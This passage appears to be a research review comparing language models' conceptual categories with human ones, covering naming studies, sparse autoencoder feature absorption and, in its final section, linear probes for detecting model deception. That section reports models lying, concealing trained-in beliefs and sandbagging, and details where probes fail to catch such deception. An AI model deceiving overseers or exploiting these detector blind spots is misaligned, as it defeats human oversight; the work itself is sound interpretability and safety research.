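*Too Categorical to be Human* presents its findings as a parallel to those of Shani and colleagues, but its evidence is stronger on this point because people and models rated the same scenarios on the same scales. The models' ratings missed some of the difference between one case of guilt and another. This does not show that models recognise fewer emotions than people, since the researchers supplied all 15 emotion names. The findings concern the models' answers and are not direct evidence about their vectors.

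### Naming objects and colours

People usually name a picture at the basic level, and models often do too. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed two open models 28,250 photographs from the Ecoset collection and asked them to describe each one "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used Ecoset's name for the object in 60% of its replies, and Molmo in 52%. Both used it slightly less often for non-living things than for living ones.

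These figures are hard to compare with human ones because nobody showed people the same photographs. Rosch's students almost always used basic names, but they were naming pictures that the researchers had chosen to fit a hierarchy. The scoring also counts every reply without the expected word as a failure to use the basic level, whether the reply is "jet" for an airplane, "animal" for an antelope or a plain mistake.

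The researchers then told the models to name the kind of expert who would study the object and to answer as that expert. Basic names fell to 54% of replies for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues compare this drop to human experts' use of narrower names. The drop is consistent with that comparison, but they did not check whether the other replies had become more specific. Introducing the expert also used up part of each reply's short length limit, so some descriptions may have ended before they named the object. The change was much smaller than the effect of expertise on birdwatchers' names in Tanaka and Taylor's study.

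Models also name clear examples of colours much as people do. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six open models on 330 standard colour chips. They compared the answers with the eleven basic colour terms of English, such as red, blue and brown. On 111 chips typical of their colours, the models matched people's names 83–100% of the time. Over all 330 chips, including many in-between shades, they matched the predictions of two mathematical models of human colour naming 64–83% of the time.

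In another test, models freely named each of 957 colours, 100 times per colour. All the models used the same 21 terms, which made up 68% of all replies. The human count of eleven includes only basic terms, so it leaves out compounds such as "light blue" and kinds of another colour such as "crimson". People use many such names when they can answer freely, as Gomez-Villa and colleagues point out. Someone can say "blue" in one task and "sky blue" in another without any change in how finely they see colours. The difference between 21 and eleven therefore does not show that models divide colours more finely than people.

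A word can also appear in a model's answers without marking a stable category. Each model gave 95,700 replies, so even a rarely used word had many chances to appear. Excluding black, white and grey, only nine of the 21 terms were the most common name for at least two colours in every model, which makes the shared vocabulary about the same size as the human basic one. A larger vocabulary can also be less consistent. Qwen2.5 often used "light" and "dark", but it had only two names that it gave to at least one colour all 100 times. GLM4.1V, which used a smaller vocabulary, had 24 such names. To show that a model's colour categories are finer than people's, researchers would need people and the model to name the same colours under the same instructions, and then measure splits and merges.

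### Listing properties and choosing examples

Models agree with people less when they choose what to mention about a word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract words, a task that people had done in an earlier study. Another model then sorted the properties into four kinds: physical or sensory, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal associations. For "art", a colourful painting is sensory and a feeling of awe is emotional. The researchers then calculated what share of each word's properties belonged to each kind, and correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words.

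The best model's average correlation was 0.38, and larger models did not reliably do better. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97, but that figure is for averages over many people, and one person listing four properties per word would score well below it. Models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. A second experiment with 235 abstract words gave similar results, with correlations of 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for groups of people.

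The models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 qualities that the researchers named, and the best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling. They can evidently judge how sensory or emotional a word is when asked, but when they can say anything about a word, they don't mention these qualities for the same words as people do.

Models also name the same member of a category more often than people do. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, while 31% of people in an earlier study named it first. Across 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but models gave it in only three of 828 answers.

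The procedures for people and models differed. The people, American undergraduates from around 2004, listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used each person's first. Each person counted once, while each model counted up to eight times. When each model was given one vote, the gap between models and people remained. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.

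This does not mean that models have narrower categories, since a model that always names an oak may still classify a willow as a tree. The top answers of models and people matched in only five of those 14 categories, so the models were not simply giving the examples that people think of first.

Training on example replies seems to strengthen these preferences. In the three open model families whose intermediate stages Parikh could test, this stage moved the models furthest towards the answers that other models give. The models already leaned towards those answers when trained only to predict text, ranking the eventual favourite first among the most common answers in 56–68% of categories.

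### Word senses at two levels

Dictionaries can divide the meanings of a word coarsely or finely, which makes them useful for testing granularity. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers at both levels. In their task, a model reads a word in context and picks its meaning from WordNet's list. For example, it must decide whether the "fields" that oil companies buy at auction are farmland or areas with oil beneath them. The best models chose the correct sense about 95% of the time.

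To study the harder cases, the researchers used several models to find 363 items whose existing labels looked doubtful. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a WordNet sense for each item, and all three agreed on only 35.5% of items. In one report of a court ruling, they disagreed about whether "evidence" had its legal or everyday meaning. When the researchers merged closely related senses without changing anyone's answers, unanimous agreement rose to 63.1%.

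The researchers also compared the lexicographers with leading models on the 307 items that yielded a usable answer. The table gives average agreement between pairs as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Senses | Two lexicographers | A lexicographer and a model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.600 | 0.551 | −0.049 (−0.092 to −0.007) |
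| Coarse | 0.805 | 0.812 | +0.007 (−0.024 to +0.037) |

With coarse senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers about as well as the lexicographers agreed with each other, while with fine senses the models' agreement was slightly but measurably lower. This difference could mean that the models merge senses that experts keep apart, or that they distinguish the same senses but draw the line between them in a different place.

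Some of the rise in agreement was inevitable, because merging senses can make different answers match but can't make matching answers differ. To measure this effect, the researchers merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised the models' accuracy on hard items by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real merging raised it by 19 to 22 points. The real groups evidently combine senses that people and models tend to confuse.

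The researchers made the coarse senses themselves, so they repeated the comparison with three public sets. In all three, the models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less (by 0.010 to 0.044) than the lexicographers agreed with each other, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It is therefore safer to say that the researchers detected no difference than that the two levels of agreement were equal.

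With coarse senses, models agreed with each other at 0.932, far more than any of them agreed with the lexicographers. So a model that matches the experts' level of agreement still differs from another expert. Philippov and colleagues attribute the models' agreement with each other to shared biases, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

### Where words and geometry agree

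The results for vectors and for answers mostly point the same way about which comparisons are harder for models.

| Study | Evidence | Better match with people | Worse match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Word vectors | Broad categories | Typicality within categories |
| *Too Categorical to be Human* | Ratings | Overall arrangement of emotions | Variation within an emotion |
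| Gomez-Villa and colleagues | Colour names | Typical colours | The full range of colours |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Ratings and lists | Ratings of named qualities | Freely listed properties |
| Philippov and colleagues | Choice of word sense | Coarse senses | Fine senses |

Models with similar colour category boundaries can place in-between colours quite differently, so it helps to test more than the boundaries. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven image models with a description of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The description allows a colour to belong partly to several of 86 categories, such as red and dark red. Clusters of the models' colour vectors matched the main human categories about equally well for all eleven models, but the correlation between the models' distances and those based on partial membership ranged from 0.44 to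 0.67.

Models' answers and their vectors conflict most on typicality. Models very strongly prefer oak as an example of a tree, but most decoders' vectors are only weakly related to people's typicality judgments. The two tests are not equivalent, because a model can name a favourite example without ranking all the others. Models' favourites also often differ from people's, so a model could have a clear typicality ranking that correlates poorly with the human one.

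None of these studies gave the same model both kinds of test on the same words. Researchers could ask an open model to sort the 1,049 items and rate how typical each one is, then compare its answers with its vectors. If the ratings matched people's but the vectors did not, the model would have information about typicality that the similarity between vectors, such as those for "robin" and "bird", does not capture. If neither matched, the weak correlations would be better evidence that the model's categories have a different internal structure from people's.

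## Whether fine features belong to the model or to the tool that finds them

Because the similarity between whole vectors can miss information, researchers also try to break vectors into parts that correspond to separate concepts. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Demircan and colleagues did to find concepts in CLIP. The entries in an SAE's dictionary are called latents, and they tend to be narrower in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary may have a single latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas and question marks. The latents alone are weak evidence about the model's concepts, because SAE training favours narrow latents whether or not the model itself treats the narrow cases differently.

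### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations from one layer of a finished model, without changing the model. For each activation vector $x$, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and most come out at zero. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $w_i$ by its activation $z_i$ and adds up the results:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i w_i+b$$

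ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,\qquad\text{with every }\lVert w_i\rVert=1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total activation, and λ sets its weight. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of using this penalty.

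In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose vectors have 768 numbers. The SAEs had from 768 to 98,304 latents, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at a time.

Researchers read latents as the model's concepts partly because of a theory about how models store concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept has its own direction and only a few are active at once. If models do this, an SAE, which reconstructs each activation from a few directions, may recover the directions the model uses. Latents also often look like concepts, because the passages that activate one most strongly tend to share an obvious theme, and turning it up can push the model's output towards that theme.

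However, an obvious theme can be misleading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A latent may also cover more than its theme. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both human concepts and latents as sets of examples in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, and ask how well the sets match. A latent that is active on every picture of a tiger might also be active on pictures of cars, so "tiger" would not necessarily describe it.

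### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. In an early example from 2023, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. Both dictionaries are for the same model, so feature splitting does not by itself show that the model splits a human category.

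In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a less obvious problem called feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some of the cases it seems to cover and a more specific latent is active instead. They found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent.

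The dictionary's S latent had a gap at "short", but the model still had the information that the word starts with S. A probe could read it from the activations, and the model could spell the word. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main S latent's was. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Turning it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

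### Why the sparsity penalty creates gaps

Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the model's activation for a labrador is the sum of the two directions, while its activation for a dog of no particular breed is the "dog" direction alone.

An SAE could learn these two directions as separate latents. On a labrador, both would then have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The SAE could instead learn a combined latent that points halfway between them. Because the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length √2 by Pythagoras, so the combined latent can reconstruct the labrador exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The "dog" latent then has to be inactive on the labrador, or the reconstruction would contain too much "dog".

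| Dictionary | Activations on a labrador | Total | Activations on another dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "dog" 1, "labrador" 1 | 2 | "dog" 1 | 1 |
| Combined latent | "dog" 0, combined 1.41 | 1.41 | "dog" 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, but the one whose "dog" latent does not fire on labradors has the lower penalty, so training favours it. If one dog in ten is a labrador, the average total activation per dog falls from 1.10 to 1.04. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result in which the combined direction can be longer than 1, so the total on a labrador falls from 2 to 1.

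An ordinary encoder can produce the gap. If the "dog" latent responds to the "dog" direction minus the "labrador" direction, its input is 1 on other dogs and 1 − 1 = 0 on labradors. This works because labradors have a direction of their own. If labrador activations were surrounded by those of other dogs, no latent could respond to all the other dogs without also responding to labradors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that requiring several latents to be active together would not help.

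Absorption can occur even when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1, which the researchers call partial absorption.

With enough latents, an SAE can learn one for each breed that combines "dog" with that breed, so the "dog" latent covers only dogs of no particular breed. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The "dog" direction remains only as a part that the breed latents share. In the example, the labrador and poodle latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because each is half "dog".

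Dorrell proved a more general result. In a dictionary that minimises the loss, if one latent is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction. He checked the conditions behind this result on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used to train the SAE. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it was active whenever a grammatical latent was. Latents can therefore form a hierarchy on one kind of text but not on another, with no change to the model. The theory describes an ideal dictionary, which practical encoders may not achieve.

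In the labrador example, the model had a separate direction for the narrow concept, but Leask and colleagues describe a case in which it does not. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six latents would be enough, but a blue square would then activate two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, and the same arithmetic gives 1.41 instead of 2. The dictionary then has a latent for blue squares, although the model represents them only through its separate directions for "blue" and "square".

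Latents can keep getting finer for as long as the dictionary grows. Whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent along their weighted sum can replace them with less total activation, because a straight line is shorter than a path with a bend. Dorrell shows that, given unlimited latents, a best dictionary can give every input its own latent. Inputs can share a latent without making the dictionary worse only if they lie in exactly the same direction from a central point, and inputs very close to that point need no latent.

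The penalty can also remove fine latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an input that contains several members of a family, such as a sentence about an apple, a banana and a pear. Each of the $k$ members contributes the shared "fruit" direction plus a detail of its own with length α. The penalty here is a fixed charge λ for each active latent. One latent per fruit costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs the input perfectly. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but loses the details, which adds an error of $\alpha^2k$. The single latent is cheaper if

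$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and α = 1, the threshold is λ = 1.5. At λ = 1, the loss is 3 with separate latents and 4 with a single latent. At λ = 2, it is 6 with separate latents and 5 with a single latent. An SAE can therefore learn fine latents or a coarse one from the same model activations, depending on the penalty λ. When the researchers trained SAEs on simulated data, the switch from fine to coarse came close to the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings.

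### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They trained a probe for each letter and found the latents that best matched it. They counted an absorption when the probe correctly identified a word's first letter, all of that letter's latents were inactive, and another latent clearly carried the information. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

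Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of which were active at a time. The same SAE spread each letter over three latents on average.

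They also trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general one was no longer active on them.

The absorption rate probably understates how often latents have gaps, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. But it was measured on spelling, which is an unusual subject, and the rate for concepts such as animals or emotions could be quite different. Newer SAEs have not eliminated the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still listed absorption and splitting among the main challenges for SAEs.

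### No single correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues found that SAEs do not produce a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. This result counts against the hope, raised by early work, that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features.

To test completeness, researchers moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated something already there. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually helped. When the dictionary for GPT-2 small doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of those in the larger one were of this kind. One was for the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error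 rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger one's error.

To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. To check that the parts were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

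This is good evidence that many narrow latents are partly combinations of broader ones. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The second SAE also has its own sparsity penalty, so its parts are not necessarily the model's basic units either.

Because there is no canonical dictionary, the amount of splitting a researcher measures can depend on which dictionary they use. Suppose people treat four equally common punctuation marks as one category. A researcher who takes latents as the model's categories will find no splitting if a small dictionary has one latent for all four marks, but two bits of splitting if a larger dictionary has a latent for each, even though the model is the same.

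### When two latents are the same feature

Researchers must decide which latents correspond before they can say that a latent in one dictionary has split in another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents by their directions, by the inputs on which they are active, and by how the model's output changes without them. These measures can give different results. If a comma latent and a question-mark latent both point in a shared "punctuation" direction, they are identical by the first measure but have nothing in common by the second.

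The researchers divide each latent's activation among several counterparts instead of pairing it with one. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, which they call its energy, and match the energy of one dictionary to that of the other at the lowest total matching cost. Suppose commas account for 75% of a punctuation latent's energy and question marks for the rest. If the other dictionary has separate latents for commas and question marks, the punctuation latent corresponds 75% to the comma latent and 25% to the question mark latent.

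Two latents can correspond even when one covers only part of the other. Two SAEs trained on the same small model from different random starting points each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The first latent is nearly contained in the second, so it would be misleading to say simply that they match or that they don't.

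The researchers also measured which latents accounted for the differences between SAEs with different starting points. In three models, at two dictionary sizes each, the strongest latents had half of the total energy but accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement. The weakest had a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. Narrow latents tend to have little energy because they are active on fewer inputs. Fine distinctions may therefore be among the least reproducible parts of a dictionary, although the study did not sort latents by how narrow they were.

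### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to keep general latents intact with a Matryoshka SAE, which consists of several nested dictionaries trained at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

In the dog example, suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "dog" but not for "labrador". If the "dog" latent is active on a labrador, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1, because only the "labrador" part is missing. If the latent is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption still saves activation in the full dictionary, but it now makes the smallest one less accurate.

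With about 40 active latents, nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents per letter from three to one. It also made it easier to remove one concept without disturbing others. But the SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in different training runs or with different numbers of active latents. Researchers also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and this choice affects which concepts count as general.

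*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each narrow latent has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 small, this method did about as well as nesting on measures of absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed the activations better. The main drawback was many dead latents, which are almost never active and so waste space.

They also found that two latents can be active together without one concept being a kind of the other. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the usual test made the political latent a child of the time latent. The researchers therefore also require both latents' directions to resemble the narrow concept's own direction, which they estimate with a probe. This second check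 matters because a Tree SAE forces its latents into a hierarchy, so finding that its "labrador" latent is active only alongside its "dog" latent would not show that the model organises dogs that way.

Another approach adds consistency to the training objective, so that repeated runs learn the same latents. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work by Haoran Jin and colleagues as an example. Consistent latents are easier to study and compare, but training for consistency can make reconstruction less accurate. It also doesn't make the latents faithful to the model. Since absorption lowers the loss in every run, an SAE could learn a "dog" latent with the same gap each time.

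### What would show that the model has fine concepts

A comma latent shows that the model's activations for commas differ from those for other punctuation, since otherwise the encoder could not separate them. As with a probe, researchers would have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses the difference.

Turning the whole latent up or down is not a good test, because a narrow latent usually contains a general concept as well. For example, the "short" latent strongly affected which first letter the model gave, but only through its "starts with S" part. The experiment was about spelling, so it does not show whether the rest of the latent matters for the meaning of "short".

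*HiPACE* reports a similar result for families of nouns. The researchers added directions to the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and measured how strongly it favoured the name of the parent category, such as "fruit". Adding the parent's direction or a child's direction, such as the one for "apple", strengthened this preference by the same median amount. Random directions had less effect. This is evidence that the model uses what the family has in common. But the test measured only the preference for the parent's name, so it could not have detected an effect specific to apples.

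A better test would keep the general part and change only the specific one. In the dog example, researchers could leave the "dog" direction in place, replace the "labrador" direction with the "poodle" one, and ask the model whether the animal has a curly coat and whether it barks. If only the answer about the coat changes, the model treats the breeds differently where the difference matters. If neither answer changes, the model may not use the distinction, or may use it only in other tasks. If both change, the edit probably disturbed more than the breed.

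The result would be stronger if random changes of the same size had no such effect. It should also hold for directions found without an SAE, such as the difference between the average activations for poodles and labradors. That difference does not depend on dictionary size or the strength of a sparsity penalty.

Latents for combinations also need to be compared with their parts. Suppose a dictionary for a model that reads football reports has a latent for "red card". If the latent is only a combination of "red" and "card", adding the directions for those two words should have the same effect as adding the latent. But if adding the latent makes the model predict that a player will leave the pitch, and adding the two directions does not, the model has a concept of red cards that goes beyond the two parts.

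Missing latents need the same caution. The smaller dictionary for GPT-2 small had no latent for "make sure", but the larger dictionary for the same model did. So a single latent for commas and question marks does not show that the model merges them. Researchers could test this by swapping the comma and question-mark activations in many sentences and checking whether the model's predictions change. If the predictions change, the model distinguishes the two marks.

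## Detectors for a human category that covers several model states

People who oversee an AI model usually describe what they want to detect with an everyday word such as "deception". They may then train a probe to recognise it in the model's activations. The probe can do well in tests and still miss much of what the word covers, for the following reasons.

1. The overseers want to detect everything that people call deception.
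2. They train the detector on examples of some kinds of deception, such as lying on instruction.
3. The model may represent other kinds, such as leaving out an awkward fact, differently.
4. A high score on the familiar kinds therefore does not guarantee that the detector will recognise the others.

A sparse autoencoder's "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors has a similar gap, but that gap comes from the sparsity penalty rather than the choice of examples. The evidence is mixed on how differently models represent the various kinds of deception.

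### How a linear probe is trained and scored

A linear probe gives each of the model's responses a score,

$$s=w^\top x+b$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant. The further $x$ lies along $w$, the higher the score. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability of deception, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until deceptive examples get probabilities near 1 and honest ones get probabilities near 0. To use the probe, overseers choose a threshold and flag every response that scores above it. They often choose a threshold that only 1% of honest responses exceed, which means a false-alarm rate of 1%.

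Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to score higher.

Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive responses of the kind used in training and 30% of other deceptive responses. If 80% of the deceptive responses in the test set are of the kind used in training, the probe detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% of them. If only 20% are of that kind when the model is in use, the same probe on the same model detects 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%.

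This gap can occur even when the two kinds of deception have a good deal in common. Suppose the scores of honest responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.33. Familiar lies have the same spread but score 4 higher on average, and 95% of them exceed the threshold. The other kind shifts the activations by the same distance, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.45 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one). Its scores therefore rise by only 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, and 30% exceed the threshold. The AUC for this kind is still 0.90, so a detector can have a fairly high AUC and a low detection rate.

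### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether one probe could cover many kinds of deception. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, statements of fact under two instructions, to act as an honest person or as a deceptive one. They used activations only from before the end of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", so that the probes would learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement was true. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that the model had written itself.

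Researchers first trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and word positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. In a separate comparison, they wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and 34 pairs with more general wording.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
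|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain was largest on a dataset that pressures the model to misstate facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 there, so it tended to give honest answers higher scores than lies. A probe trained on convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model told the truth anyway, and the standard probe flagged its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

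The gain of 0.108 is higher than an overseer could expect in practice, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. To check how much luck mattered, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the choice is not mostly luck, but choosing this way requires labelled examples of the deception in question. They also chose probes by type alone, using artificial datasets for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight.

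The probes for the 16 types of deception also fell into four clusters when the researchers compared their scores on the same responses. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one cluster, with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for citing made-up sources was on its own. People evidently have more words for deception than these probes tell apart, so an overseer would not need a detector for every word.

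The activations contained enough information to detect most of the deception. Probes trained on examples from each test dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The probes trained on simple instructions had mostly found a direction that did not suit the new cases.

### When lying is spontaneous or trained in

Prompts that tell a model to lie are a convenient source of examples of deception, but overseers are more concerned about deception that nobody requested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For spontaneous deception, the prompt described a situation with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive responses detected and the share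 of honest responses not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 98% on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous deception itself. The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, much as in the invented example. Chance would give about 0.01. The two forms of deception therefore share a substantial component, and training on the spontaneous form seems to transfer better.

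The results were worse when a classifier had to identify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised 99.5% of spontaneous honest responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Training on spontaneous examples raised the last two figures to 93% and 77%. Some of the errors may be harmless, since a fabrication labelled as an omission would still alert an overseer. The model produced few fabrications without instructions, so the fabrication figures are uncertain.

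Training can also produce models that lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. One version believed the user was female and used that in translations, but said it did not know the user's gender. Two activation probes had median balanced accuracies of 85% and 81% on prompted lies, but 52% and 65% on the trained-in lies.

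Part of this drop comes from the threshold. The probe that fell to 52%, close to chance, still had an AUC of 0.75, so its scores contained some information that was lost at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds using answers to ordinary requests, aiming for 1% false alarms. An influential 2025 study of deception probes had reported detecting at least 96% of lies at that false-alarm rate, but they found a calibration error in it, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

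A probe can even rank an unfamiliar kind of deception backwards, scoring lies as less deceptive than honest answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six types of probe on general examples of lying and tested them on a model that falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. At the two layers they tried, 11 of the 12 AUCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. Reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.12 into 0.88, but the probe would then misrank the kinds of deception it had ranked correctly.

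### Evidence for a shared direction

A probe trained on one kind can transfer poorly to another even if the two have a common direction, because training may fail to find it. In the invented example, a probe pointing midway between the two directions would detect 86% of each kind with 1% false alarms. It would do slightly worse than the original probe on the familiar kind, but far better on the other.

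Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and specific truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in five areas: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained in any one area worked well in the others but was close to chance on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the areas and several kinds of lying did well on all of them. After the researchers removed the shared directions from the activations, other directions remained that separated truth from falsehood in only one area. A probe trained on one kind of example may therefore find a mixture of general and specific directions.

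Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why training misses the general direction. Their probe, trained on role-play scenarios, had an AUC of only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability). They then limited the probe to about 14 of the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. Still trained only on role-play, it reached 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging. However, they needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose the 14 directions. When a language model instead chose directions that seemed likely to generalise, without seeing any sandbagging, the AUC was 0.662.

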